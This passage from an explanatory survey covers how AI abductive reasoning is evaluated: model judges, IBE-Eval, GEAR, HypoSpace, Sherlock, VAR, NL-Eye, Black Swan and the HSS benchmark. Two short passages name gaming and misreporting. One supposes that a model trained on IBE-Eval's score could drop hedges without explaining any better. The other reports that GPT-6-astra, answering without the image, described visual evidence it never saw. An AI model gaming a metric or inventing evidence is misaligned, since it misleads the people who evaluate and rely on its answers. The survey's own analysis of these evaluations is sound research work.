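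Some of that improvement may come from length, since the expanded explanations averaged 78 tokens, about three times as many as GPT-4's own, and raters may like detail. But length doesn't fully explain such preferences. When GPT-4 revised its own explanations, they stayed about the same length, and raters still preferred the revisions 33.8 percent of the time and the originals 21.2 percent.

Raters often disagreed about which explanation was better. Their agreement was 0.43 to 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A win rate also depends on what the explanations are compared with. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, a language model preferred GPT-5.4's explanations to crowdworkers' explanations 84.0 percent of the time, but to expanded versions of the crowdworkers' explanations only 61.5 percent.

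The same experiment shows that similarity measures can be badly misleading for current models. GPT-5.4 had the highest win rate of the 11 models but the second-lowest BERTScore. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest BERTScore, but its explanations beat the crowdworkers' only 54.5 percent of the time.

### Using a language model as the judge

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers now often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. The score depends heavily on what they ask the judge.

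*AbductionBench* used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to judge most of its free-form answers by comparing each one with a single reference explanation. The judge gave a 1 if both identified the same underlying cause and a 0 otherwise. Paraphrases and different levels of detail were acceptable. If the reference says that a burglar broke in, an answer that a thief came in through the window scores 1, while "something happened" rightly scores 0. An answer that a raccoon got in also scores 0, even if it explains the observations well.

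*Wiring the 'Why'* used Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and gave it no reference on ART. The judge decided whether the answer was a valid explanation connecting the two observations, considering whether it was plausible, clear and explained anything. The raccoon explanation could pass this test, but without a reference to compare it with, a lenient judge might also pass a weak or vague explanation.

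Using a model as a judge only makes sense if its verdicts agree with people's. *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (Dalal, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-3.5. Language models wrote an explanation for each of two possible answers to questions about cause and effect, and GPT-3.5 picked the better explanation. The rank correlation between its judgments and people's was 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match, and was not statistically significant. On average, GPT-3.5 picked the explanation for the correct answer 54 percent of the time, barely above chance. The human judges, who were the paper's own authors, did so at least 90 percent of the time.

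GPT-3.5 is now very old, and the 2026 judges are probably much better, though how much better is unclear. For *AbductionBench*, Salimi and colleagues read random samples of the judge's decisions and revised its instructions, but they didn't systematically measure how often it was right. Even a 10 percent error rate would matter when two models are a few points apart, particularly if the judge favored one model's style.

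### Measuring the qualities of an explanation

Dalal and colleagues also developed an alternative called IBE-Eval, named after inference to the best explanation. It scores an explanation on four qualities without needing a reference explanation. The model first writes its explanation as a chain of "if... then" steps, along with the assumptions behind them.

Suppose the question is why the pavement is wet, and the two possible answers are that it rained and that a neighbor had a birthday. A model could defend them like this:

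- If it rains, water falls on the pavement. If water falls on the pavement, the pavement gets wet.
- If a neighbor has a birthday, guests come to a party. If guests come to a party, they spill drinks on the pavement. If they spill drinks on the pavement, the pavement gets wet.

IBE-Eval first measures consistency, or whether the conclusion follows logically from the cause and the steps. GPT-3.5 translates the explanation into the programming language Prolog, and a program looks for a proof. Both explanations pass because their steps lead from the cause to the wet pavement.

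It measures parsimony, or simplicity, in two ways. Proof depth is the number of rules in the proof, which is 2 for rain and 3 for the birthday. Concept drift is the number of new nouns in the explanation:

Drift = |N_E − (N_p ∪ N_c)|

Here N_E, N_p and N_c are the sets of nouns in the explanation, the premise and the conclusion. The rain explanation adds only "water", so its drift is 1. The birthday explanation adds "guests", "party" and "drinks", so its drift is 3.

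Coherence is how strongly the "if" part of each step supports the "then" part, averaged over the steps. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another scores each step. The birthday explanation should get a low coherence score, because most parties don't end with drinks on the pavement. Finally, another trained model measures uncertainty from hedging words such as "probably" and "might".

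A linear regression combines these measures into one score. Dalal and colleagues fitted it on a small set of examples to predict whether an explanation supports the correct answer. IBE-Eval selects the answer whose explanation has the highest score. It chose correctly 70 to 77 percent of the time, depending on the dataset and which model wrote the explanations. Its correlation with human judgment was 0.64, about twice that of the GPT-3.5 judge.

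Consistency was almost useless by itself, at 51 to 55 percent, because the models could build a valid argument for almost anything. Hedging was the best single predictor. Explanations of wrong answers also had about 6 percent more proof steps and 10 percent more new nouns. This gives some support to Lipton's idea that loveliness is a guide to likeliness.

IBE-Eval may detect which answer the model already favored more than the quality of the explanation. A model that already assigns rain a high probability may produce a short, confident explanation for it and a rambling, hedged one for the birthday. IBE-Eval also doesn't check facts, so a short, confident and false explanation can score well. A model trained to maximize the score might learn to drop hedges such as "probably" without producing better explanations.

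### Scoring several hypotheses together

When several hypotheses fit the evidence, a good reasoner should be able to think of more than one. GEAR, a framework He and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore scores a set of hypotheses. According to *AbductionBench*, GEAR requires the hypotheses to be executable, meaning a computer can run them as code.

Suppose a machine turns the number 2 into 4. It might double its input, square it, or add 2. GEAR scores the set on three qualities:

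- Consistency is whether a hypothesis reproduces the observations. All three do.
- Generalizability is how many new inputs a hypothesis makes predictions about. "It doubles the input" covers every number. "It turns 2 into 4" covers only the case already observed, so it scores poorly, as an empty explanation should.
- Diversity is whether the hypotheses behave differently. For an input of 3, the three hypotheses predict 6, 9 and 5. "It doubles the input" and "it adds the input to itself" use different words but always make the same prediction, so having both adds nothing.

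GEAR doesn't need a reference answer. Its generalizability score measures how much a hypothesis predicts, whether or not the predictions are correct, so GEAR tests correctness separately on hidden cases. Its main limitation is that it can only score hypotheses a computer can run, which excludes everyday explanations such as "a raccoon climbed through the window".

HypoSpace (Chen et al., 2026) uses problems for which a program can list every hypothesis that fits the evidence. It measures how many of the model's hypotheses are valid, how many are distinct, and how much of the full list they recover.

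Suppose a lamp lights when at least one of three switches is on. If the lamp is lit, seven combinations of switches could explain it. A model that gives ten answers, eight of them valid, has a validity of 80 percent. But if those eight answers include only three different combinations, the model has found only 43 percent of the seven. A model could reach 100 percent validity by repeating one correct answer ten times.

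Recovery bears directly on van Fraassen's "bad lot". If all seven combinations are equally likely, there is a 57 percent chance that the true one isn't among the three the model produced. HypoSpace can measure recovery only because a full list of possible explanations exists, and nobody can write such a list for what happened in Jenny's house.

### Is writing an explanation harder than choosing one?

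*AbductionBench* concludes that proposing an explanation is harder than recognizing one. When models had to write explanations instead of choosing them, their average score fell from 84.5 to 38.2 percent on ART and from 82.8 to 47.5 percent on e-CARE. Half of the eight language models were small ones, which lowers the averages. But the results in *Wiring the 'Why'* are completely different for ART:

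| Test | Models | Selection | Generation | How generation was scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Average in AbductionBench | 84.5% | 38.2% | Same cause as one reference |
| ART | Llama 3.3 70B | 85.2% | 92.6% | Valid explanation |
| ART | GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 94.0% | Valid explanation |
| DDXPlus | GPT-5.4 | 98.7% | 63.0% | Correct disease among three answers |

Part of the fall in AbductionBench scores comes from guessing. With two options, a model that can solve 69 percent of the questions and guesses the rest will score 84.5 percent. Guessing doesn't raise the score when the model has to write its own answer. The fairer comparison on ART is therefore between 69 and 38.2 percent, which reduces the gap from 46 points to 31. On e-CARE, the same correction reduces the gap from 35 points to 18.

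Much of the remaining gap on ART probably comes from the scoring. Three models in *Wiring the 'Why'* scored between 83.6 and 85.2 percent on selection, close to the AbductionBench average, and wrote valid explanations 90 to 93 percent of the time. Even Qwen2.5 3B, a small model that scored only 65.8 percent on selection, wrote valid explanations 64.6 percent of the time. The newer models in AbductionBench are unlikely to be much worse than these at writing explanations. Many of their answers were probably reasonable but named a different cause from the reference.

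The validity scores could be too high, though. The judge chose GPT-5.4's explanation over the human one in 71.3 percent of comparisons, and that of Qwen2.5 7B, another small model, in 46.6 percent. The people who wrote ART's explanations had to keep their sentences short and simple, so their explanations may be easy to beat. The judge may also be biased toward the way language models write.

A simple experiment would show how much the one-reference rule lowers scores. ART has several human-written explanations for most stories, so researchers could give the AbductionBench judge one person's explanation as the answer and another's as the reference. If people also scored about 40 percent, the models' low scores would be little evidence that their explanations are poor, whereas a human score of 80 percent would mean that weaker explanations account for most of the models' shortfall from a perfect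 score.

The e-CARE result is harder to interpret because the dataset's original generation task differs from its selection task. In the generation task, the model receives both the cause and the effect and has to state the general fact that connects them. For the heated copper block that burns Tom's fingers, the answer would be that copper conducts heat well. The model doesn't have to find the cause, so a lower score on this task wouldn't show that finding causes is harder than choosing them.

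The best evidence for a real gap between selection and generation comes from DDXPlus, a set of patient cases with known diseases. In the selection version, GPT-5.4 ranked a list of possible diagnoses, and the correct one was among its top three in 98.7 percent of cases. In the generation version, it had to name three diagnoses without a list, and the correct one was among them in only 63.0 percent. Even its first choice from the list was correct more often than that, in 79.75 percent of cases.

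Each case has a correct answer, so the model can't lose points for a different explanation that is equally good. Some of the 36-point gap still comes from the scoring. The list makes the right answer easier to guess and gives the model the dataset's names for diseases. Without the list, a model gets no credit for naming a broader or narrower form of the right disease. But GPT-5.4 had three attempts at each case, and near misses would have to be very common to explain the whole gap. Thinking of the right diagnosis does seem to be harder for it than recognizing one, though probably by less than 36 points.

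## How does the Sherlock dataset test inference from an image?

The Sherlock dataset, introduced in *The Abduction of Sherlock Holmes* (Hessel, Hwang and colleagues, 2022), tests whether a model can recognize what a person would infer from a detail in a picture. It has 363,000 of these inferences across 103,000 images. The paper argues against scoring explanations that models write themselves, partly because an empty explanation is as easy to write for a photograph as for a story. For example, "this is a photo" is always true.

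### Clues and inferences

Each entry in Sherlock pairs a clue with an inference. The clue describes something visible, such as "people wearing nametags", and one or more boxes on the image mark where it is. The inference is something the picture doesn't show, in this case that the people don't know each other. In another entry, the clue is wet pavement and the inference is that it has rained recently. In Peirce's terms, the clue is the observation and the inference is the hypothesis.

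About 81,000 of the images are photographs from Flickr, and 22,000 are stills from movies. Hessel and colleagues selected and trained 266 crowdworkers, who annotated the images in February 2021. For each image, a worker picked three to five clues, drew boxes around them and wrote an inference for each clue. The instructions encouraged workers to think beyond what the picture literally shows while staying realistic.

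Workers could choose any detail, so the clues include signs, food, furniture and weather. In a sample of 150 clues, 36 percent were about people, compared with 94 percent in VCR, the earlier dataset that supplied the movie stills. Workers also complained that it was hard to find anything interesting to write about repeated subjects such as zebras, so the researchers sorted the Flickr photographs into 80,000 groups of similar images and used one from each.

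Workers rated their confidence in each inference, choosing "definitely" for 31 percent, "likely" for 51 percent and "possibly" for 18 percent. Almost all of the "definitely" inferences could still be wrong.

Three other workers then checked each of 17,000 entries. They found 97.5 percent of the entries reasonable and 71.9 percent interesting, and judged the boxes accurate in 98.3 percent. But a reasonable inference may still be false, and nobody could check whether, for example, it had rained. Sherlock's answer key therefore records what people guessed, unlike DDXPlus, where each patient case has a known disease.

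Those guesses depend on who made them. In a trial round, 70 workers saw a bedroom with action figures on the bed, and many concluded that the room was a boy's. Hessel and colleagues stress that they study such inferences without endorsing them. All the workers were in the United States, Canada, Britain or Australia, and some inferences rely on local knowledge, such as what kind of street has a 20 mph speed limit.

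### One score for three tasks

The model receives an image *i*, a region *r* marked by boxes, and a candidate inference *f*. It returns a number *s* for how plausible the inference is:

s = m(i, r, f)

The model doesn't receive the written clue, so it has to detect the wet pavement from the image. Hessel and colleagues use this score in three tasks, called retrieval, localization and comparison.

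In the retrieval task, the model scores about 1,000 inferences for one region of an image. A worker wrote one of them for that region, and the others come from random entries. The candidates in one example include "The traffic is bad in this area" and "this man needs glasses to see". The main measure is how often the model gives the right inference the highest score. Random guessing would pick the right one 0.1 percent of the time.

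Most of the wrong candidates are unrelated to the picture, so a model can reject them without comparing plausible explanations. Others may fit the picture well. If another worker wrote "it rained last night" about a different wet street, a model that ranks that sentence first gets no credit. Retrieval can therefore mark a good answer wrong, as can grading a free-form answer against a single reference.

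In localization, the model has to match the inferences about an image to the regions that prompted them. One example has the inferences "People can purchase them", "She is there for shopping" and "The price for the towels". Suppose the regions show towels, a woman and a price sign, and a model gives these made-up scores:

| Inference | Towels | Woman | Price sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can purchase them | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
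| She is there for shopping | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| The price for the towels | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Each region can have only one inference, and a program finds the matching with the highest total score. Here the highest total is 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.2, which matches all three inferences to the correct regions. "People can purchase them" would go to the price sign, the wrong region, if it were matched alone. Elimination therefore helps the model somewhat, and random matching is right 30 percent of the time.

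A harder version replaces the workers' boxes with 100 boxes from an object detector. The model picks one, and the choice is correct if its overlap with a worker's box is more than half of the area the two boxes cover together. Guessing succeeds 7.9 percent of the time.

In the comparison task, the model ranks ten inferences about one region of an image, and the researchers check its ranking against human ratings. For example, one picture shows men marching with bags. People are likely to accept that the men are soldiers and that the picture dates from the Second World War, but unlikely to think that they are porters. Two workers rated each inference from 1 to 3, giving 19,000 ratings on 957 images.

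The measure uses only pairs of candidates that a worker rated differently. The model is right about a pair if it puts the two in the same order as the worker did. Hessel and colleagues rescale the resulting accuracy so that guessing scores about 0 and perfect agreement scores 100:

score = 2 × (accuracy − 50)

On the rating scale, a 1 means that the inference is irrelevant or demonstrably wrong, a 2 means that it is probably true but a different region would support it better, and a 3 means that it is probably true and the marked region supports it. Because a 2 and a 3 differ in where the evidence is, the comparison task also tests localization to some extent.

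### Drawing the region on the image

The best models in the 2022 experiments were versions of CLIP, which OpenAI had released the year before. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that turns a sentence into a list of the same length. It scores an image and a sentence by the cosine similarity of the two lists, which measures how closely they point in the same direction when treated as vectors.

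CLIP normally takes a whole image and has no separate input for a region, so Hessel and colleagues marked the region by drawing a colored box on the image. In early experiments, this worked better than changing CLIP's design.

They then trained CLIP contrastively, which means that it learned to give matching pairs higher scores than mismatched ones. Each training step uses a batch of N entries. Let s_ij be CLIP's score, multiplied by a scaling factor, for the marked image of entry i and the inference of entry j. The loss for entry i is

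L_i = −log( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) )

The fraction is the share of the total that goes to the right inference. Suppose a batch has three entries, and the wet street scores 3 with the right inference, "it has rained recently", and 1 and 0 with the other two. The right inference has a share of 84 percent, and the loss is 0.17. If the right inference scored 1 and one of the wrong ones scored 3, the right one's share would be 11 percent and the loss would be 2.17. Training adjusts both networks to reduce this loss over many batches. Each batch held between 64 and 512 entries, depending on the version of CLIP.

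During training, the wrong inferences in a batch are ones people wrote about other regions, usually in other images. CLIP therefore learns what people tend to infer from a given kind of scene, but it seldom has to choose between two good explanations of the same detail. The retrieval task is very similar to this training, while the comparison task requires finer distinctions.

The best model's retrieval score rose from 31.8 to 33.4 percent when half of its training examples used the written clue, a literal description, instead of the inference. Each example was labeled as a clue or an inference. The test still used only inferences.

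### How the best 2022 model compares with people

With the comparison scores converted back to percentages of pairs, the results on the test set were:

| Task | Guessing | Best CLIP model, 2022 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, right inference first | 0.1% | 33.4% | Not measured |
| Localization, workers' boxes | 30.0% | 87.2% | 92.3% |
| Localization, detector's boxes | 7.9% | 40.6% | Not measured |
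| Comparison, pairs in the right order | 50% | 63.6% | 71.2% |

The model does best at matching inferences to the workers' boxes, where it is about five points below the human score. The human score comes from one person who matched the inferences for 101 images, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Retrieval is much easier with literal descriptions. When Hessel and colleagues replaced the inferences with literal clues, the same model ranked the right clue first 57.5 percent of the time, 24 points more than with inferences. Some of that difference seems to come from having to go beyond what is visible, and some probably comes from how general the inferences are. For example, "it has rained recently" fits many more pictures than "a puddle beside a red mailbox".

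On comparison, the model's original score was 27.1 and the human score was 42.3. Agreement between people is also low, with one person's ratings predicting the order of another's on only 71.2 percent of pairs. The short rating scale may be part of the reason. If one worker rates two candidates 3 and 2 and another gives both a 3, the second worker's ratings don't rank them. The researchers broke ties at random for the models, and if they did the same for people, such a pair would count as agreement only half the time. For example, if 40 percent of pairs were ties and people agreed on 85 percent of the rest, overall agreement would be about 71 percent.

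The human score is not an upper limit, because it measures how well one person predicts another. A model could do better by predicting what most people think. Suppose there is a majority order for each pair, and each worker independently follows it with probability q. Two workers then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

For this to equal 0.712, q has to be about 0.83. A model that always gave the majority order would therefore agree with a worker on 83 percent of pairs, which is a score of about 65 instead of 42.3. On the same assumptions, the best 2022 model matches the majority order on about 71 percent of pairs, and a typical worker matches it on 83 percent. A model that scored above 42.3 would predict a person's ratings better than another person does, but it could still be far from a perfect judge of what people find plausible.

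### Candidates chosen by a CLIP model

Hessel and colleagues used a version of CLIP they had already trained on Sherlock to choose the ten candidates for each comparison. They kept only inferences that this model scored above the one the worker had written for the region. From these they chose ten that had high plausibility scores and differed from one another. They then favored images whose candidates had high scores overall.

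The ten candidates therefore all come from other entries and never include the worker's own inference. They may all be poor explanations, which is van Fraassen's "bad lot" problem. This matters less here than in a test that asks for the true explanation, because the model only has to judge which candidates are better than others.

The selection may still put CLIP at a disadvantage, as adversarial filtering did to BERT in ART. The Sherlock results are consistent with this. In retrieval, one of the smaller CLIP models ranked the right inference first 30.6 percent of the time, compared with 19.8 percent for UNITER, an older model. But UNITER scored higher on the comparison task, by 22.9 to 21.3. The researchers suggest that UNITER is worse at rejecting large numbers of irrelevant candidates, which the comparison task doesn't require. Repeating that task with candidates selected using UNITER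 would help separate the two explanations.

### What the model gets wrong

The researchers looked for a pattern in the best model's comparison errors by trying to predict whether it would do better or worse than average on each of the 340 validation images on which people agreed most. Predictions based on features of the image scored 55 percent, where 50 is chance. Those based on features of the inferences scored 54 percent, and those based on how much people agreed scored 57 percent.

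A low score on Sherlock can come from poor vision as well as poor reasoning. In one example, the model fails to notice that a florist has set up shop on the deck of a ship. In another, it treats the bars of a bed frame as bars on the outside of a window. In a third, it mistakes a "no parking" sign for one that allows parking. The model seems to have misread the picture in all three cases, and its inference might have been sensible if the picture had shown what it detected. The model does use both the marked region and its surroundings, since it did worse when it could see only one of them.

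### Do the inferences explain the clues?

Hessel and colleagues define abductive reasoning as making "the most plausible inference in the face of incomplete information". This is broader than Peirce's definition, which requires the hypothesis to account for the observation. Forecasting rain from clouds, for example, fits the broader definition but not Peirce's, because the rain wouldn't explain the clouds.

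Peirce's schema provides a simple check. If the inference were true, would the clue be a matter of course? Some of the paper's own examples pass and others don't:

| Clue | Inference | Does it explain the clue? |
|---|---|---|
| Wet pavement | It has rained recently | Yes, as its cause |
| Smoke at an outdoor gathering | Something is being grilled | Yes, as its cause |
| People wearing name tags | They don't know each other | Yes, as their reason for wearing them |
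| Large trash containers | There is a business nearby | Yes, as the reason they are there |
| Baked potatoes on a ceramic plate | This is a side dish | No, it only classifies the food |
| Patches of snow beside a freeway | The roads are very icy | No, cold weather explains both |

The potatoes would look much the same if they were the main course, so knowing that they are a side dish does little to explain why they are on a plate. The inference relies on how people usually serve potatoes, which makes it closer to induction. The snow example combines abduction with prediction, because a person can infer cold weather as an explanation for the snow and then predict ice on the road from the cold.

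Under the instructions, the clue had to trigger the inference, but the inference didn't have to explain the clue. Hessel and colleagues sorted the entries by topic but not by whether the inference explains the clue, so nobody knows how common each kind is. Labeling a few hundred test entries and scoring the two kinds separately would show whether models do worse on explanations.

A model can apparently also get a fairly high score without learning any explanations from Sherlock. When the researchers trained one of the smaller CLIP models only on literal clues and tested it on inferences, it ranked the right inference first 23.0 percent of the time, compared with 30.5 percent for the same model trained on inferences. On the comparison task, it scored 19.7 against 21.2. Learning to connect pictures with descriptions was enough for most of the score, perhaps because CLIP already represents sentences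 about rain and sentences about wet streets similarly.

Few of the entries involve anything surprising in Peirce's sense. *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026), which introduces a newer dataset of images and text, criticizes Sherlock for including only common situations. Smoke at a barbecue, for example, is not surprising. A model can do well in such cases by learning what usually goes together, but this knowledge would help it less with an unusual scene.

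### Later results and the closed leaderboard

*RCA* (Zhang, Ee and Fernando, 2024) achieved the highest scores at the time on most of Sherlock's measures. Its method uses an enlarged view of the marked region alongside the full image. It leaves most of CLIP unchanged and trains small added modules called adapters. The best model ranked the right inference first 40.4 percent of the time and matched 89.7 percent of inferences to the workers' boxes. It scored 31.7 on comparison, meaning it put 65.9 percent of pairs in the right order.

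More than half of the improvement on comparison came from a stronger version of CLIP, which already scored 29.6 with the 2022 method of drawing a box. Much of the rest seems to come from the enlarged view. When Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller version of CLIP in full, without adapters, replacing the drawn box with the enlarged view raised the comparison score from 23.1 to 27.3. This fits the earlier error examples, since a model given a clearer view of a detail is less likely to misread it.

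Zhang and colleagues argue that training on clues and inferences together helps their model learn how hypotheses cause observations. But the training doesn't distinguish causes from other associations. It rewards the model for connecting the potatoes with "side dish" just as it does for connecting the wet pavement with rain.

General training data from a language model can work nearly as well as Sherlock's human-written data. In *Localized Symbolic Knowledge Distillation for Visual Commonsense Models*, Park, Hessel and colleagues (2023) tested BLIP-2, a vision-language model, which scored 19.5 on Sherlock's comparison task without special training. They then gave ChatGPT written descriptions of 250,000 images and had it write questions, answers and reasons about particular regions of the images. BLIP-2 scored 29.7 after training on a million of these, compared with 30.5 after training on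 Sherlock.

ChatGPT received only text descriptions of the images, so much of what BLIP-2 needed to learn about plausible inferences was available from text. However, the two sets of training data were not fully independent, because the program that described the regions for ChatGPT was trained partly on Sherlock's clues, and the images in both sets came from the same two collections.

These models are all old now, and there seem to be no published Sherlock scores for the large vision-language models of 2025 and 2026. The amount of computation required may be one reason for the lack of retrieval scores. The test set has about 23 groups of 1,000 inferences. CLIP can process each image and each sentence once, in about 46,000 steps, and then compare the results. A model that has to read the image and the sentence together would need to score about 23 million combinations. The comparison task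 would take much less computation, with only 4,720 combinations in the test set.

Getting an official score is now difficult too. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which maintains the dataset, keeps the test answers private and used an online leaderboard to score submissions. Ai2 announced on its *Leaderboards* site that it would archive the site in mid-May 2025 and accept no new submissions.

Researchers can still use the validation set, whose answers are public. According to Ai2's *Sherlock* code repository, which includes the scoring programs, results on the validation and test sets are usually similar. But the validation answers were online before current models were trained, so a model could score well partly because it memorized them.

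## How well do models explain what they see in other image and video tests?

In Sherlock, the model only ranks sentences people have already written, and most of the scenes are ordinary. Other visual tests require models to describe an event they can't see, choose between pictures of possible causes, or work out the reason for something odd. People do much better than models on all of them. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from models being worse at abduction, because a model that misreads a picture will usually explain it wrongly too.

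### Describing a hidden event

In *Visual Abductive Reasoning*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2022) hid one event from a video and had models write a sentence describing it. The models saw blank frames in place of the hidden event and also had to describe the visible events. One video shows a woman walking onto a diving board and later standing on a podium, waving to the audience. The hidden event is her dive, which made only a small splash. The dataset, VAR, has 8,606 examples from 3,718 videos, which include YouTube clips, television shows and films.

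The scores measure how similar the model's sentence is to one written by a person who knew what happened. For hidden events, ten volunteers scored 40.6 on BERTScore, and REASONER, the model that Liang and colleagues built, scored 30.6. For visible events, the volunteers scored 45.3 and REASONER scored 34.9. REASONER was about ten points behind people in both cases, so its low score on hidden events is little evidence that it is especially weak at abduction.

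In January 2026, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AbductiveMLLM*, introduced a system that generates several hypotheses before settling on one:

1. A vision-language model writes a caption for each visible event.
2. GPT-4o-mini, which receives only the captions, proposes many possible hidden events.
3. A filter compares the proposals with the video and keeps the best three.
4. Qwen2-VL, a small vision-language model, receives the video and the three proposals and writes the final explanation.

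The filter represents the start of the video, the proposal and the end of the video as vectors. When the hidden event is in the middle, the score for a proposal Y is

score(Y) = cos(X_start + X_Y, X_end)

The filter gives a hypothesis a high score if adding it to the start gives something close to the end. It therefore scores the hypothesis against both observations together, like the joint version of BERT in the ART experiments. Chang and colleagues also connected Qwen2-VL to an image generator during training. The generator learns to draw the scene from Qwen2-VL's output, and its errors help to train Qwen2-VL.

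Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on VAR, which raised Qwen2-VL's BERTScore from 30.0 to 36.0. The full system reached 36.8. The added parts made more difference on CIDEr, which gives extra weight to unusual shared phrases. They raised it from 50.8 to 57.0, compared with 147.8 for people. Keeping ten proposals instead of three lowered CIDEr to 53.7, which was worse than using no proposals.

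These measures have the same weakness here as in the story tests. In one video, a man plays frisbee with his dog, and in the hidden part he throws the frisbee again and the dog returns it. After training, Qwen2-VL wrote that the dog runs after the frisbee and brings it back to the trainer. Chang and colleagues count this as a failure because it leaves out the throw, but it is a good account of what happened. Training on VAR may raise scores partly by teaching a model to write sentences like the annotators'.

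### Choosing between explanations

*NL-Eye* (Ventura, Toker and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem of grading sentences by adapting ART's format to pictures. The model sees a premise image and two hypothesis images, and picks the more plausible hypothesis. In one example, the premise shows a man with a broken leg, and both hypotheses show a wet floor, one with a warning sign and one without. The floor without a sign is the better explanation, since a sign would have made the man more careful. Annotators wrote the scenes, and two of the researchers used image generators to create the pictures, making 350 sets of three images.

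The order of the pictures strongly affected some models. When GPT-4o received the three images separately, it chose correctly 97 percent of the time if the right picture came first and 16 percent if it came second. Ventura and colleagues therefore gave credit only when a model was right in both orders. Under this rule, random guessing scores 25 percent, but a model that always picks the picture with the brighter top-left corner scores 50 percent, because its choice doesn't depend on the order.

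People scored 85 percent. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 60 percent with the three images joined into one, but only 16 percent with separate images. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4 Vision and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 46 and 51 percent with separate images, no better than the corner rule.

The models also had to explain their choices. Crowdworkers reviewed the explanations for correct choices, and an explanation passed if at least one worker accepted it. Even by this lenient standard, only 50 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations and 44 percent of GPT-4o's passed, compared with 95 percent of people's.

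Peirce's schema starts from a surprising fact. *Black Swan* (Chinchure, Ravi and colleagues, 2024) draws such facts from 1,655 videos of accidents and pranks, each divided into a beginning, an unexpected event and an aftermath. In the Detective task, the model sees the beginning and the aftermath and chooses what happened in between from three options.

Most of the wrong options are people's mistaken guesses. An annotator watched only the beginning of a video and wrote three guesses about what would happen next, then watched the aftermath and rejected any guesses that no longer fit. The wrong options are therefore plausible to a model that doesn't use the aftermath. In one video, a garbage truck lifts a tree. The right answer is that the truck malfunctions and drops the tree, but GPT-4o chose the option in which the truck parks and collects trash, partly because of green bins nearby. In Bayesian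 terms, it relied on the prior for garbage trucks and gave too little weight to the evidence.

GPT-4o scored 65.1 percent on Detective, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The better of two students from the researchers' lab scored 90.0 percent, so this human score is closer to what a careful person can do than to the average person's score.

In Detective's answer key, the right option is an explanation that the annotator found plausible after seeing the beginning and the aftermath, even if the hidden part of the video did not confirm it. In 319 of the videos, the hidden part refuted every such explanation. GPT-4o scored 57.0 percent on questions about these videos and 67.1 percent on the rest. Chinchure and colleagues suggest that models struggle with very unpredictable events, but part of the drop may come from the answer key, because a model that worked out what really happened could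 lose points on these questions.

### Questions that people answer at a glance

The models in those two tests are now old. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 much newer ones in October 2026. Its benchmark, HSS, has 522 questions, 288 about images and 234 about videos. The questions cover far more than abduction, including whether a car would fit into a parking space and who in a room has authority. Some ask for explanations, such as why a person stops chasing a bus.

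The model writes a free-form answer to each question. Each question has a reference answer and a rubric of one or more facts that the model's answer must contain, and an answer that misses any of them gets no credit. About 72 percent of the questions require only one fact. Claude Opus 5 grades the answers against both the reference and the rubric, without seeing the image or video. When Guo and colleagues had two judges from other companies regrade five models' answers, any two of the three judges agreed on more than 95 percent of them. This is good evidence that the grading is consistent, though all three judges relied on the same reference answers.

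Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and only 15 percent passed three rounds of review. Reviewers rejected a question if enlarging part of the image would make the answer obvious, if it needed expert knowledge, or if they didn't all agree on the answer. People scored 93.1 percent on the remaining questions. GPT-6-astra did best among the models with 53.6 percent, followed by GPT-6.1-sol with 46.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 44.6. The selection favors people because it removed the questions on which they disagree, but that doesn't explain the models' low scores.

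Two of the 11 categories come closest to abduction. Retrodiction questions ask what happened earlier, and mechanistic causality questions ask what is physically causing something in the scene. The table compares them with two other categories. The category scores use one attempt per question, while the overall scores are averages of three attempts.

| Questions about | Number | GPT-6-astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
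|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past events (retrodiction) | 50 | 56% | 48% | 42% |
| Physical causes (mechanistic causality) | 33 | 61% | 45% | 39% |
| What will happen next | 51 | 53% | 43% | 39% |
| Beliefs, feelings and motives | 51 | 45% | 27% | 35% |
| Everything in HSS | 522 | 53.6% | 44.6% | 41.6% |

GPT-6-astra correctly answered about 58 percent of the 83 questions about past events and physical causes, slightly above its overall score. The margin of error with so few questions is about 11 points, so the difference could be luck. Guo and colleagues don't give a human score for these two categories alone, but people scored 97.0 percent when questions about what will happen next were also included.

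Requiring reviewers to agree makes grading easier, but it also excludes many of the cases abduction is used for. Guo and colleagues wanted questions whose answer is "forced rather than merely plausible", but the conclusion of an abduction is usually only plausible. One question asks what caused a pile of items and debris. GPT-6-astra answered that an earthquake had likely toppled and shattered gravestones and other stone structures. This was marked wrong because the reference answer is that the image doesn't show the cause. By Peirce's standard, the earthquake, which the model called "likely", could have been a reasonable suspicion.

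### The same questions without the picture

A model might answer some questions from the wording alone. To check this, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-6-astra the questions without the images or videos. Its score fell from 53.6 to 6.6 percent. In three attempts at each question, it got 67 questions right at least once but only four right every time.

Many of the blind successes were lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rower passed in front of or behind another boat. Others came from information in the question. For example, GPT-6-astra was asked what recent process most likely created the muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing, and what visible evidence supports that conclusion. It correctly answered that it was a flash flood or mudflow, which the words "muddy channel" and "rescue workers" already suggest. It then described uprooted trees and exposed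 roots in a picture it had never received, and this invented evidence happened to match the rubric.

The 6.6 percent probably underestimates what guessing could achieve. The instructions for the blind test told the model not to guess if it lacked information, so some failures may be refusals to answer. If a third of the questions had two possible answers, a model that always guessed would score about 17 percent. Repeating the test with an instruction to always give a best guess would settle this. Even so, most of GPT-6-astra's normal score must depend on the picture.

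### Tools and longer reasoning

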